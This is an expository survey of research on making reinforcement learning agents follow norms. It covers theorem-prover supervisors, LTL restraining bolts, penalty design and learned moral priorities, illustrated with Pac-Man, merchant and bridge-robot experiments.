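With the vegan norm, the hungry policy ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, down from 1,740 without it, and won just as often. Its score fell because it earned fewer points from ghosts. In the first paper, the same combination ate no ghosts in 100 games, which suggests that 100 games were too few to reveal rare failures.

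The supervisor saves a record whenever no permissible action exists. In nearly all of these records, Pac-Man was between two ghosts, and in one, a ghost blocked the way out of a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues argue that no other deadlocks are possible under the vegan norm, because two ghosts cannot block three or more exits.

A designer changes the norm by editing the list. The vegan norm is two rules, one for each colour of ghost, and deleting the orange one gives the "vegetarian" version. The supervisor then immediately stops removing moves towards orange ghosts. The policy already rates those moves highly, so the agent does not have to learn anything new. In the tests, it went back to eating orange ghosts and left the blue ones alone.

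In an early trial of 100 vegetarian games, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. The two had moved into a power pellet's cell together, and the game made the ghost scared before resolving the collision. The supervisor had checked for violations before the ghost became scared, so it found none. Adding a norm against entering such cells with a ghost nearby prevented this. However, when the researchers trained the agent for longer, the problem did not occur in 1,000 games even without the extra norm. So how often an agent breaks its norms depends partly on its training, even when a separate program enforces them.

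The "cautious" norms forbid Pac-Man from eating power pellets, so that no ghost becomes scared. Pac-Man can still win but seldom does. The policy keeps ranking a step onto the power pellet first, the supervisor keeps removing that step, and the next best action may be to stop. In that case, Pac-Man stands still until a ghost eats it. The "over-cautious" norms close off whole regions that contain food, which makes winning impossible. Pac-Man obeys them and loses every game.

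Neufeld and colleagues also tried norms that depend on the past. Under the "all-or-nothing" norm, Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has eaten one. The translator therefore has to keep a fact such as "violated" from one move to the next. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. When the norm allowed it to eat only more ghosts of the same colour as the first, it broke the norm 57 times and ate 68 ghosts.

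They call this a significantly higher rate of violation than under the plain vegan norm, and suggest that the extra points for permitted ghosts affected the learner and led it into more traps. If so, the agent was learning while the supervisor was running, and learning and supervision were less separate than the design implies. But the difference is only 12 to 14 violations in 1,000 games, which could easily be chance.

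No two norms in any of these norm bases directly contradict each other. Almost all the norms are prohibitions, and the permissions only create exceptions to them. The first paper concedes that the game offers few opportunities for meaningful ethical norms, and the second leaves more elaborate conflicts to future work. The closest thing to a moral dilemma is the corridor, where Pac-Man has to eat one ghost or the other.

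The one contrary-to-duty obligation is that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Neufeld and colleagues applied it to a single recorded deadlock, in which going west, going east and stopping all broke the vegan norm. Going west or east also broke this obligation, but stopping did not, so the supervisor recommended only stopping. This shows that lesser-evil selection can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, but they did not report a series of games played with the obligation in place.

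### A filter that sees one step ahead

The supervisor checks only the next action, so it cannot stop a policy from taking permissible steps into a state where every action is a violation. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a one-way lane that leads to a private road. When the car reaches the private road, it must either trespass or reverse illegally.

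Suppose the short route through the lane earns 10 points and a longer public road earns 6. Stopping in the lane is also illegal.

1. At the junction, turning into the lane breaks no norm, and neither does taking the longer road. The supervisor allows both.
2. The policy prefers 10 points to 6, so the car enters the lane.
3. At the private road, driving on, reversing and stopping each break one norm. The three actions tie as the lesser evil.
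4. The policy chooses among them and drives on to collect its 10 points.

A car with no supervisor at all would have taken exactly the same route. The supervisor's only contribution is a record of the trespass.

Neufeld and colleagues first proposed adding a norm that forbids the step before the trap, as they did with the power pellet. Here, the designer would forbid turning into the lane. They admit that this does not fully solve the problem, because designers cannot always find a feasible rule for each trap, and that the agent needs some way to plan ahead. A shield, a similar device from research on safe reinforcement learning, works out which moves could lead to unsafe states before the agent starts. But Neufeld and colleagues wanted designers to be able to change the norms while the agent was running, and the temporal logic used for shields handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly.

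### Using the prover during training

The second answer is to let the agent learn from the prover's verdicts. Neufeld (2022) calls this norm-guided reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. Whenever the agent takes an action during training, the supervisor checks whether the norms forbid it. If they do, the agent receives a penalty p, which can be any negative number; otherwise, it receives 0.

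This is multi-objective reinforcement learning, so the agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future penalties. In the car example, let p be −1 and let each step into the future reduce the value of a reward or penalty by a tenth. For simplicity, the 10 and 6 already include this reduction. The estimates at the junction are then:

| Action | Future reward | Future penalties |
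|---|---|---|
| enter the one-way lane | 10 | −0.9 |
| take the longer road | 6 | 0 |

Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. In the first, which is lexicographic, the car keeps only the actions with the best estimate of future penalties and then picks the one with the highest reward, so it takes the longer road. The second multiplies the penalty estimate by a weight w and adds it to the reward estimate. The lane is then worth 10 − 0.9w, so the car takes the longer road only if w is greater than about 4.4.

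According to Neufeld, the approach works whatever the size of the penalty. Changing p from −1 to −10 multiplies every estimate of future penalties by 10, which leaves their order the same, so the policies that minimise penalties are also the same. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't matter for the lexicographic method. For the weighted sum, the difficulty mostly shifts to choosing the weight, which would have to be above about 0.44 for a penalty of −10, instead of 4.4 for a penalty of −1. Someone still has to find that weight, though earlier work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues showed that a suitable one exists and gave a method for finding it.

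For the first experiment, Neufeld used a one-ghost 5 × 3 maze that was small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table. The norms were more abstract than before: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games with and without the supervisor removing forbidden moves.

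| Learner | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary Q-learning | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| lexicographic | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| weighted sum | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| ordinary Q-learning | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| lexicographic | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| weighted sum | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The two multi-objective learners arrived at the same policy, which is good evidence that the description of the norms does not depend on how the learner combines its goals. Training alone still left about 142 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games. Most of these violations were avoidable, since the same learners ate only one ghost when the supervisor removed forbidden moves. The mathematical guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training did not quite reach. Supervision alone prevented the violations but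 ruined the agent's play. Combining the two gave the best results. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a dissertation on the whole project, Neufeld (2023) judges the two techniques "effective, albeit flawed, and best utilized in tandem".

The results are less clear-cut in the full-sized maze, where the agent calculates its estimates from features. An ordinary learner with the supervisor ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. A weighted-sum learner ate 34 without the supervisor and 21 with it. Learning from penalties therefore seems to help the agent avoid traps, as the answer to the objection requires, but the agent does not avoid all of them.

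The lexicographic learner never left its starting position. Staying there carried no risk of a violation, and under strict priority no number of points can make up for even a tiny risk. The weighted-sum learner played normally under the same norms, so the two techniques no longer produced the same behavior.

A second problem appeared when Neufeld added permission to eat the blue ghost. In the small maze, both learners went back to eating it, as the ordinary learner did. In the large maze, the weighted-sum learner ate only 18 blue ghosts in 1,000 games despite the permission. Its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn a norm that depended on colour. With separate features for blue and orange, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. The learner's inputs had to be redesigned before it could follow the same norms.

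### Conflicts and broken obligations

Neufeld identifies two weaknesses in this version. One is that the agent receives no penalty for breaking a norm when a stronger norm overrides it. This seems right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but wrong if the agent caused the conflict itself, for example by making two promises it could never both keep. In that case, we might want the agent to learn to avoid such conflicts.

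The other, more serious weakness concerns contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to meet a friend for lunch and, if it does not, ought to apologise. It is now too late for lunch, and the agent can either apologise or go home. Since it can take only one action at a time, the obligation to go to lunch forbids both. Both therefore receive the same penalty, and the agent has no reason to apologise.

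Neufeld's paper of 2024 repairs this by counting violations. An agent violates a norm when the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is true. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the best estimate of future penalties.
2. Of these, keep the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Of these, take the action with the highest estimate of future reward.

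The test case is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them to market. "Pacifist" norms forbid the merchant to enter areas with bandits, and require it to negotiate, which includes handing over its goods, if bandits attack there. The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area on the map, so it must break the first norm. If the penalty ignores the number of violations, fighting and handing over the goods are penalized equally, and the trained merchant fights to keep its goods. If the penalty counts violations, the merchant hands over the goods, because that violates one norm while fighting violates two.

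The new definition also solves a problem with obligations that an agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose that singing to the bandits counts as negotiating, as handing over the goods does. The older supervisor would have had to replace the obligation to negotiate with separate obligations to sing and to hand over the goods, each of which would have forbidden the other action. Now the prover only checks whether the chosen action counts as negotiating, so either action fulfils the obligation.

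On another map, the merchant must either enter a second dangerous area or stay out of it and later pass through two more. The trained merchant enters it. Neufeld presents this as an advantage, since the agent breaks a norm once to avoid breaking it twice. But the view that one may break a prohibition so that it is broken fewer times is controversial, and many people who think it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge would reject it.

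The agent also minimises violations only in a limited sense. The future penalty is the same whether a step violates one norm or five, and the number of violations is used only to break ties. Later violations also matter less than immediate ones. If a penalty shrinks by a tenth with each step of delay, two violations seven and eight steps away have a total penalty of about 0.48 + 0.43 = 0.91. One violation now has a penalty of 1, so the agent would accept the two later violations to avoid it.

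### The lake

Counting violations gives a sensible result for the two drowning children. Suppose the designer writes one obligation to save each child, and neither choice affects later penalties. Saving either child violates one obligation and walking away violates two, so the agent saves one child, and its policy determines which. The obligations do not deadlock the agent, because neither forbids saving the other child. Both remain in force, as on the conflict reading of Horty's logic, and the record contains a violation whichever child the agent saves.

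The simpler case of the child and the lunch goes wrong. If the designer writes one rule for the promise and one for the rescue, going to lunch and saving the child each violate one rule. Ranking the rescue above the promise doesn't help, because the two rules don't have opposite conclusions. The two actions tie, and an agent that has learned to value lunch goes to lunch.

Neufeld acknowledges that the method cannot resolve indirect conflicts like this one, and suggests giving violations different weights. The four rules described earlier would also resolve it. If the rules about the child rank higher, going to lunch violates two norms and saving the child violates none, so the supervisor would treat breaking the promise as fully compliant.

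Weights can create ties as well as break them. Neufeld's dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot must obey orders and, with lower priority, protect itself. A weakly worded order and a strong interest in self-preservation balance exactly, so the robot circles its destination without reaching it.

### The three tests

The same norms can be used with different learners. The supervisor needs only the facts about the current state and a list of possible actions, and Neufeld and colleagues attached it even to an agent that moved at random. All the agents that learned used some form of Q-learning without a deep neural network, so the experiments cover a fairly small range of learning methods. Learners that share a description can still behave differently, as the one that never moved and the one that could not distinguish colours show.

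As with the penalty and the filter for the lake agent, a change of norms requires retraining only if the prover sets penalties during training. If the prover both sets penalties and filters the trained agent's actions, as Neufeld recommends, the filter would enforce a new prohibition immediately, although the agent might get stuck as the cautious Pac-Man did. A new permission would probably have little effect until retraining, because the filter can only remove actions and the policy would still avoid the newly permitted one.

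Neufeld also found a way to run the prover in advance. Its output depends only on the norms, the action and the labels used in the norms, so a program can work out the number of violations for every combination and store the results in a table. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and reduced training time by about 99.5 per cent. Changing the norms means rebuilding the table, and each extra label doubles the number of combinations, so 30 labels would give more than a billion for each action.

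The supervisor's verdict on a single action passes the third test because the table includes no rewards or learned policies. The agent's final choice depends more on learning. The policy breaks ties, and in the 2024 version the estimate of future penalties comes before the violation count. The agent learns that estimate from experience, so two merchants with the same norms but different training could choose differently about whether to enter the second dangerous area.

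## Norms as temporal formulas with penalties

The supervisor's theorem prover judges one action at a time, so for norms about the past, the designer has to carry facts such as "violated" from one move to the next. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express time within the norm itself. It adds four operators to propositional logic: X a means that a holds at the next step, F a means that a holds now or at some later step, G a means that a holds now and at every later step, and a U b means that a holds until b does. A version called LTLf covers sequences that end, such as a game or a walk to lunch.

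*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses LTLf to influence learning agents. The name comes from a device that restricts what droids can do in *Star Wars*. The paper assumes that an agent and the authority that sets its rules may describe the world in different terms. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It knows its own position and where the people, drinks and snacks are. The authority wants it to bring everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. To check this, the authority needs each person's identity and age and a record of what they have received, none of which the robot has.

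### From a formula to a reward

The construction has four steps:

1. The authority writes a formula about its own features and attaches a reward to it.
2. A standard algorithm turns the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as new facts come in. Some states are "accepting", and the automaton is in one of these exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula.
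3. The bolt gives the automaton's current state to the agent as an extra feature. The agent's state is now a pair, made up of what it could already see and the state of the automaton.
4. An ordinary RL algorithm learns on these pairs. It receives the agent's own reward, plus the bolt's reward when the history satisfies the formula.

Suppose the agent at the lake can sense only its own location, and a child is in the water only on some days. The authority has a camera and writes G(p → F w), where p is "a person is in the water" and w is "the agent is in the water". This formula requires the agent to go in, then or later, whenever a person is in the water. The automaton needs two states, *clear* and *owed*, of which only *clear* is accepting. It starts in *clear*, moves to *owed* when the camera shows a person and the agent is not in the water, and returns to *clear* when the agent goes in.

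Lunch earns 1, as before, and the bolt pays 5 at the end of the walk if the automaton is in *clear*. If wading in always works but means missing lunch, the totals are:

| Agent's state | Walk on | Wade in |
|---|---|---|
| shore, *clear* | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| shore, *owed* | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The agent learns to wade in when the extra feature is *owed* and to go to lunch otherwise, even though it never sees a child. The automaton also splits *away* into two states so that a duty to apologise can apply in one of them, which the designer previously had to do by hand.

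### What the theorem separates

Let S be the set of the agent's own states and Q₁, ..., Qₘ the state sets of the automata for m formulas. The main theorem is that learning with a bolt reduces to ordinary RL on an MDP whose states are Q₁ × ... × Qₘ × S and whose reward is

R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over every formula i whose automaton is in an accepting state.

An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the agent with its bolt, so any algorithm that can learn in an MDP will work. The theorem also lets the agent and the authority use separate vocabularies. The agent never sees the authority's features, the authority doesn't need to know the agent's, and nobody has to write down how the two are related, because the world or a simulator supplies the connection during training.

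The bolt still changes the agent. Each formula adds a feature to the agent's input, so nobody can simply attach a bolt to a policy that has finished training. The authority also has to know roughly how large the agent's rewards are, since a bonus of 5 would have little effect on an agent whose other rewards are in the thousands. The number of states in the automaton may also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

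The proof also needs an unstated assumption, that the agent's features and the automata together contain everything relevant to what happens next. It treats old facts as irrelevant because the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the new facts, but the new facts can depend on the old ones. Suppose the authority had written G¬(p ∧ l), where l is "the agent has left". The automaton for this formula stays in its starting state until the agent breaks the rule, so the agent at the shore gets the same input whether or not there is a child in the water, and it cannot learn to treat the two cases differently. G(p → F w) demands nearly the same thing, but it does give the agent the information it needs.

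De Giacomo and colleagues tried one bolt on two agents that play Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The bolt requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right. One agent could only move the paddle, while the other could also shoot at the bricks. Both learned the required order, the first after an hour of training and the second after five minutes, though their walls differed slightly. After about a minute of simulation, the party robot, serving two people, found a policy that satisfied its bolt. All these agents used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, so only the theorem supports the claim that other algorithms would work.

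A trained agent is not guaranteed to satisfy the formula, because the authority can write any formula, including one that is impossible to satisfy.

### Several norms in one formula

Unlike safety constraints, norms are rules that people expect agents to break sometimes, and further norms apply when they do. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), asked how well LTL handles such violations. They first proved that no LTL operator can behave like "it is obligatory that". Suppose some formula were true of exactly those histories that comply with the obligation to do p. Its negation should then mean that p is not obligatory. Nobody can violate the absence of an obligation, so every history would satisfy the negation. A history in which the agent does p would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is a contradiction.

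LTL can still describe which histories comply with a norm. For "p is obligatory when q", the formula is G(q → p), called a compliance specification. This works for a single norm about states. If the norm has an exception, either someone writes it into the condition by hand, or a program finds the states that violate the norm by running a theorem prover on every combination of labels.

Norms about actions are harder to handle, because labels usually describe states. If a car at a red light is obliged to stop, the prover can derive the obligation but not that the car stops, so the program counts every state with a red light as a violation. The program makes the opposite mistake with a ban on drinking while driving, because it finds no violation in the state "driving" even though the driver can take a drink in that state. Neufeld and colleagues needed a second algorithm that also lists mandatory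 and prohibited actions.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are harder still. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. Drivers should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the vehicle behind is closer than that, they should slow down to leave more room in front. The missed lunch shows what goes wrong in the logic. Let m be "the agent meets its friend" and a be "the agent apologises". Joining the two norms gives

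m ∧ (¬m → a),

which is logically equivalent to m. The apology has dropped out. Once lunchtime has passed, nothing the agent does can make the formula true, so an agent trained only to satisfy it has no reason to apologise.

Conflicts produce a similar result. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that if an agent cannot obey all its norms, every policy has zero probability of satisfying their conjunction, so all policies are equally good. With the two children in the lake, saving one would be no better than walking away. Like deontic explosion, in which everything becomes obligatory, this is useless for deciding what to do.

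Their remedy was to let the agent suspend a norm and take a penalty. Each norm has its own automaton and weight, and at every step the agent chooses which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton and adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot has a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking over people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting humans get injured. The robot plans from a known model of its environment and does not learn by trial and error.

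### From rewards to penalties

A restraining bolt gives each norm its own reward, which is an advantage over a single long formula. But most norms are conditional, and G(q → p) is true for as long as q is false. An agent rewarded at every step for compliance therefore collects reward even when the norm doesn't apply, and it can collect more by taking longer.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), give the example of the merchant who carries wood and ore to market. The merchant receives 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each one it delivers. A norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt gives the merchant a reward of r for every step at which it complies. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, r must be above 103.1 for the merchant to leave the wood alone. But r must be below 60.0, or the merchant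 will stay among the bandits, repeatedly failing to escape and collecting r. No value of r meets both conditions.

The first figure is based on the merchant losing only one reward from the bolt when it takes wood. In the original construction, an "always" formula stays false once the agent has broken it, so the merchant would lose all its later rewards from the bolt as well, and any r between about 22 and 60 would work. Again no r works if the tree is on the last square before the market, where the merchant has only one of these rewards left to lose. De Giacomo and colleagues also allow a bolt to give its reward only at the end of an episode. That removes the reason to delay, but an agent that has broken the norm once then has nothing to lose by breaking it again.

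Neufeld and colleagues reversed the restraining bolt so that it describes violations, such as F(q ∧ ¬p), and penalizes each one. They based this normative restraining bolt on Alan Ross Anderson's idea (1958) that violating an obligation necessarily leads to a sanction. After a violation, the automaton returns to an earlier state so that it can detect the next one. The formulas can mention actions as well as states. When an exception applies, the bolt offsets the penalty with an equal reward.

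Their main case study gives the merchant the "pacifist" norms again, now with a separate penalty for each kind of violation:

| Violation | Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| entering a dangerous area | F danger | 5 |
| not handing over the goods | F(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | 120 |

The merchant cannot avoid the first dangerous area, where it receives a penalty of 5 if it hands over its goods and 125 if it fights. The contrary-to-duty obligation therefore still affects the merchant's penalty after it has broken the main obligation. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant handed over its goods in the first area and then avoided the second, although the route through the second area offered more resources. If the automaton had not returned to its earlier state, the merchant would have entered the second area too, because it would have faced the same punishment whether or not it did.

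The penalty for keeping the goods is 24 times the penalty for entering. The merchant loses its earnings when it hands over the goods, so it takes a large penalty to make handing them over worthwhile. The penalties therefore measure how tempting a violation is at least as much as how bad it is, and the ratio does not mean that the norm against keeping the goods is 24 times as important.

In another test, the bolt imposed a penalty of 100 for taking wood and offset it with a reward of 100 if the merchant had none yet, and the merchant took wood exactly once. In a third, a penalty of 50 for reaching the market after sunset led the merchant to choose a shorter, less profitable route. The researchers found all these penalties by trial and error.

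### Penalties that break a ranking

Trial and error becomes risky when some norms are supposed to take priority. Suppose a designer ranks rescuing people above keeping promises and sets the penalties at 2 for failing to rescue someone and 1 for breaking a promise. The agent has promised to meet three friends separately, and rescuing a child would make it miss all three. Leaving the child incurs a penalty of 2, while breaking the promises incurs a total of 3, so the agent leaves the child. If the designer raises the penalty for failing to rescue someone to 10, the agent will still leave the child when a rescue would break eleven promises.

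Some designers want weights to add up in this way. Hatschka and colleagues deliberately gave three lesser obligations the same total weight as one greater one. But a designer who meant "rescue always comes first" has not expressed it. The vacuum cleaner's large weights have the same weakness. Unless it discounts later penalties, the robot would let a human be injured for one step to avoid suspending the norm against damage to itself for 201 steps.

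### One objective for each norm

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan let the designer rank the norms and have a program work out the penalties. They treat each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective RL, so the agent learns an estimate of future violations for each norm rather than one estimate of all future penalties. Later violations count for less in these estimates.

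They first consider norms that do not conflict, meaning that in every state at least one available action is best for every norm at once. They prove that some policy then minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm separately. The condition excludes moral dilemmas. At the lake with two children, swimming to the near child is best for one obligation and swimming to the far child is best for the other, so no action is best for both and the theorem does not apply.

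To handle conflicts between norms, the designer ranks them all in an "ordered normative restraining bolt". The program looks for policies that minimise violations of the top norm, then keeps those that violate the second norm least, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy meeting this definition always exists and that, with suitable penalties, any policy that maximises the ordinary weighted total will meet it.

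Finding those penalties takes two steps. First, an algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds all the policies that would be best under some set of penalties. Then a linear program finds the smallest penalties that make the desired policy better than all the others. In the example with three promises, if the penalty for breaking a promise is 1, the penalty for leaving the child has to be above 3. If each lunch also earns the agent 1 point, the agent gains 3 points and avoids 3 in penalties by leaving the child, so the penalty for leaving has to be above 6. No penalty is right for every environment, because the penalty needed depends on how many promises are at stake and how much the agent could gain.

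The experiments again use the merchant:

| Norms | Penalties found | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| reach the market by sunset; avoid dangerous areas (ranked lower) | 15.5 and 57.5 | went through one dangerous area and avoided another |
| avoid dangerous areas; if attacked, hand over the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second |
| take no wood, with an exception from step 15 | 88.1 | left the first tree alone and used the exception at the second |

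The norms in the first row conflict because every route to the market goes through a dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. When the sunset norm was added and ranked higher, the merchant accepted the one violation it could not avoid. The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant already wants to reach the market to sell its goods. Someone inspecting the agent would therefore have to check the ranking, since the penalties alone would suggest the wrong priorities.

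Finding the two penalties in the first row took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even for a small grid. Value iteration also normally uses a model of the environment, so this step gives up part of the advantage of an agent that can learn without one.

A complete ranking is awkward in the case of the two children, because the designer would have to rank the obligation to save one child above the obligation to save the other. Neufeld and colleagues mention that their method could support some partial rankings. With equal penalties and no ranking, as in the 2024 version, the agent would save the child whose rescue led to more reward, and its record would show one violation.

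### Switching norms on and off

Because each norm has its own estimate, a designer can suspend a norm by multiplying its penalty by 0 and restore it by multiplying by 1. The wood exception worked this way. The merchant learned it during training, but it did not affect the merchant's choices until step 15. Suspending a norm may require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the computationally intensive search through policies or retraining the agent.

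This has two limits. The agent must already have learned an estimate for the norm, so a new norm still requires training. The estimates also appear to be based on the agent returning, after its next action, to the policy it learned with all the norms in force. Suppose there is a forest three steps off the merchant's usual route and the designer lifts the ban on wood. The first step towards the forest still looks like a waste of time, because the estimate is based on a policy under which the merchant won't collect wood there. The adjusted policy may therefore be an improvement but not the best one available.

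### Deep learning and a direct conflict

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applies the bolts to agents that use neural networks and gives up strict ranking of norms. Under strict ranking, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. An earlier lexicographic Pac-Man agent never left its starting position for the same reason.

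A program searches for penalties rather than calculating them. It proposes a set of penalties, trains agents with them, and scores the results. To compute the score, the program rates how well the agent obeys each norm from 0 to 1 and multiplies each rating by a power of a number b, using larger powers for more important norms. It then adds these products to the agent's share of the highest possible game score.

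Suppose one policy scores 0.95 on the more important norm and 0.60 on the other, and a second policy scores 0.96 and 0.30. With b = 10, the norms have weights of 100 and 10. The first policy gets 95 + 6 = 101 and the second gets 96 + 3 = 99, so the search selects the first. With b = 100, the weights are 10,000 and 100, and the search selects the second policy, which scores 9,630 to the first's 9,560. A small b lets a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight loss on a major one. In the reported tests, raising b slightly improved compliance with the top norm and greatly worsened compliance with the one below it.

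The new Pac-Man tests include a direct conflict, which the supervisor's tests lacked. The "hungry" norm, which ranks above the vegan norm, requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. A third norm requires it to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The researchers used two common learning methods. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each action with a neural network, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. The researchers trained 20 agents for each row below and tested each in 10,000 games.

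| Norms | Learner | Games that broke "hungry" | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| none | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% | 44 |
| hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
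| hungry, vegan and stop | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% | 856 |
| hungry, vegan and stop | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

The agent trained with PPO handled the conflict as the designers wanted. It usually ate one ghost, which satisfied the more important norm, and then ate no more. It also nearly always stood still afterwards when the third norm required it.

DQN, by contrast, broke the hungry norm in about 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent, so it broke neither norm in about half of its games. This is possible only if Pac-Man never reached 100 points in those games. The agent avoided the dilemma by playing badly, which the formulas permit. The search had used PPO to choose the penalties, so DQN might have done better with penalties tuned for it. When the researchers added a permission to eat blue ghosts, Pac-Man could obey both norms by eating one. DQN then broke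 the hungry norm in 17 per cent of games, or 8 per cent with an alternative set of penalties.

On the vegan norm alone, both learners did better than two rival deep RL methods, whose agents ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game. Agents that learned from pictures of the game still obeyed the vegan norm, but training failed whenever a ban on eating ghosts was combined with the hungry norm. Neufeld and colleagues blame the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty at 100 points.

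The search needs much less memory than the exact calculation, but it takes a lot of computing time. It trained 500 agents for each set of norms. For the longest training runs, at about five hours per agent, that is roughly 2,500 hours on a single processor core. As a check, the researchers also ran the search on the merchant. It found different penalties from the exact method but the same policy.

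### The three tests

The same formulas work with tabular Q-learning, Sarsa, DQN and PPO, a wider range of learners than the supervisor was tested with. The penalties are harder to reuse because they depend on the agent's other rewards and on how well the learner handles delayed penalties. The formulas also need labels, which Neufeld and colleagues assume something like an object detector could supply. They warn that labelling mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing penalties.

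Changing a norm requires retraining in every version except the ordered bolts of 2025, which can suspend and restore norms the agent has already learned. The deep learning version lost this ability because standard deep RL software supports only one combined reward.

Whether a history breaks a norm depends only on the formula and the labels, so that verdict passes the third test. The formulas don't derive new obligations, though, so the designer or a deontic reasoner must work out beforehand what counts as a violation.

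The versions differ on which norm an agent should break when norms conflict. In the 2024 version, this depends on how the penalties compare with the agent's rewards, so the merchant might start to fight for ore if it became twice as valuable. Rewards also affect the result of the 2026 search, which includes the game score when it chooses between policies. The ordered bolts define the right policy only by the ranking and the expected number of violations. A higher price for ore would not change the right policy for the merchant, but someone would have to calculate new penalties to make the merchant follow it.

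## Agents that learn which moral reasons take priority

A designer using an ordered restraining bolt must rank all the norms before training starts, and few designers could do this for every conflict an agent might meet. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) proposed that the agent learn the norms and their ranking from people who correct it. The designer fixes only the form of the moral theory, which is Horty's logic of default rules and priorities. The paper contains no experiments, but Dargasz (2025) built such an agent for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, and tested it in small simulated worlds.

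In their example, a robot has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a part of the bridge where someone stands, it pushes that person in. The hard case is when one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge. The robot can wait for the bridge to clear or go straight to the rescue. Both works call this a moral dilemma but leave open whether one of the duties prevails.

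### From labels to an action

Baum and colleagues have the agent repeat the following procedure at every step:

1. It reads the labels of the current state, such as "a person is on the bridge" and "a person is drowning".
2. It consults its reason theory, a list of rules that lead from a label to a duty, together with a ranking of those rules. At the start, the theory is empty.
3. It works out which duties it cannot fulfil together. Each duty corresponds to a set of action sequences that would fulfil it, and duties conflict if no next action fits all of them.
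4. It finds the stable sets of rules, as Horty defines them. If there are several, it picks one at random.
5. A filter, called a moral shield, removes every action that does not fit the duties in that set. The learned policy chooses from the rest.
6. A moral judge looks at what the agent did. If the action was acceptable, the judge stays silent. Otherwise, the judge names the duty the agent should have fulfilled and the reason for it.

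After a correction, the agent adds a rule linking the reason to the duty, unless it already has one. It then ranks this rule above every rule in the set it had acted on.

The random choice in step 4 implements the disjunctive reading of an unresolved conflict, because the agent fulfils the duties in one stable set or another. (Both works print the definitions of the disjunctive and conflict readings the wrong way round.)

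### The bridge before and after a correction

The agent might learn its theory in this order:

| Situation | Rules so far | What the agent does | The judge's correction | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone on the bridge | none | steps onto the bridge | wait, because someone is on the bridge | adds *wait* |
| someone drowning | *wait* | carries on with the delivery | rescue, because someone is drowning | adds *rescue* |
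| both, in conflict | *wait* and *rescue*, unranked | picks *wait* at random | rescue, because someone is drowning | ranks *rescue* above *wait* |
| both, in conflict | *rescue* above *wait* | goes to the rescue | none | nothing |

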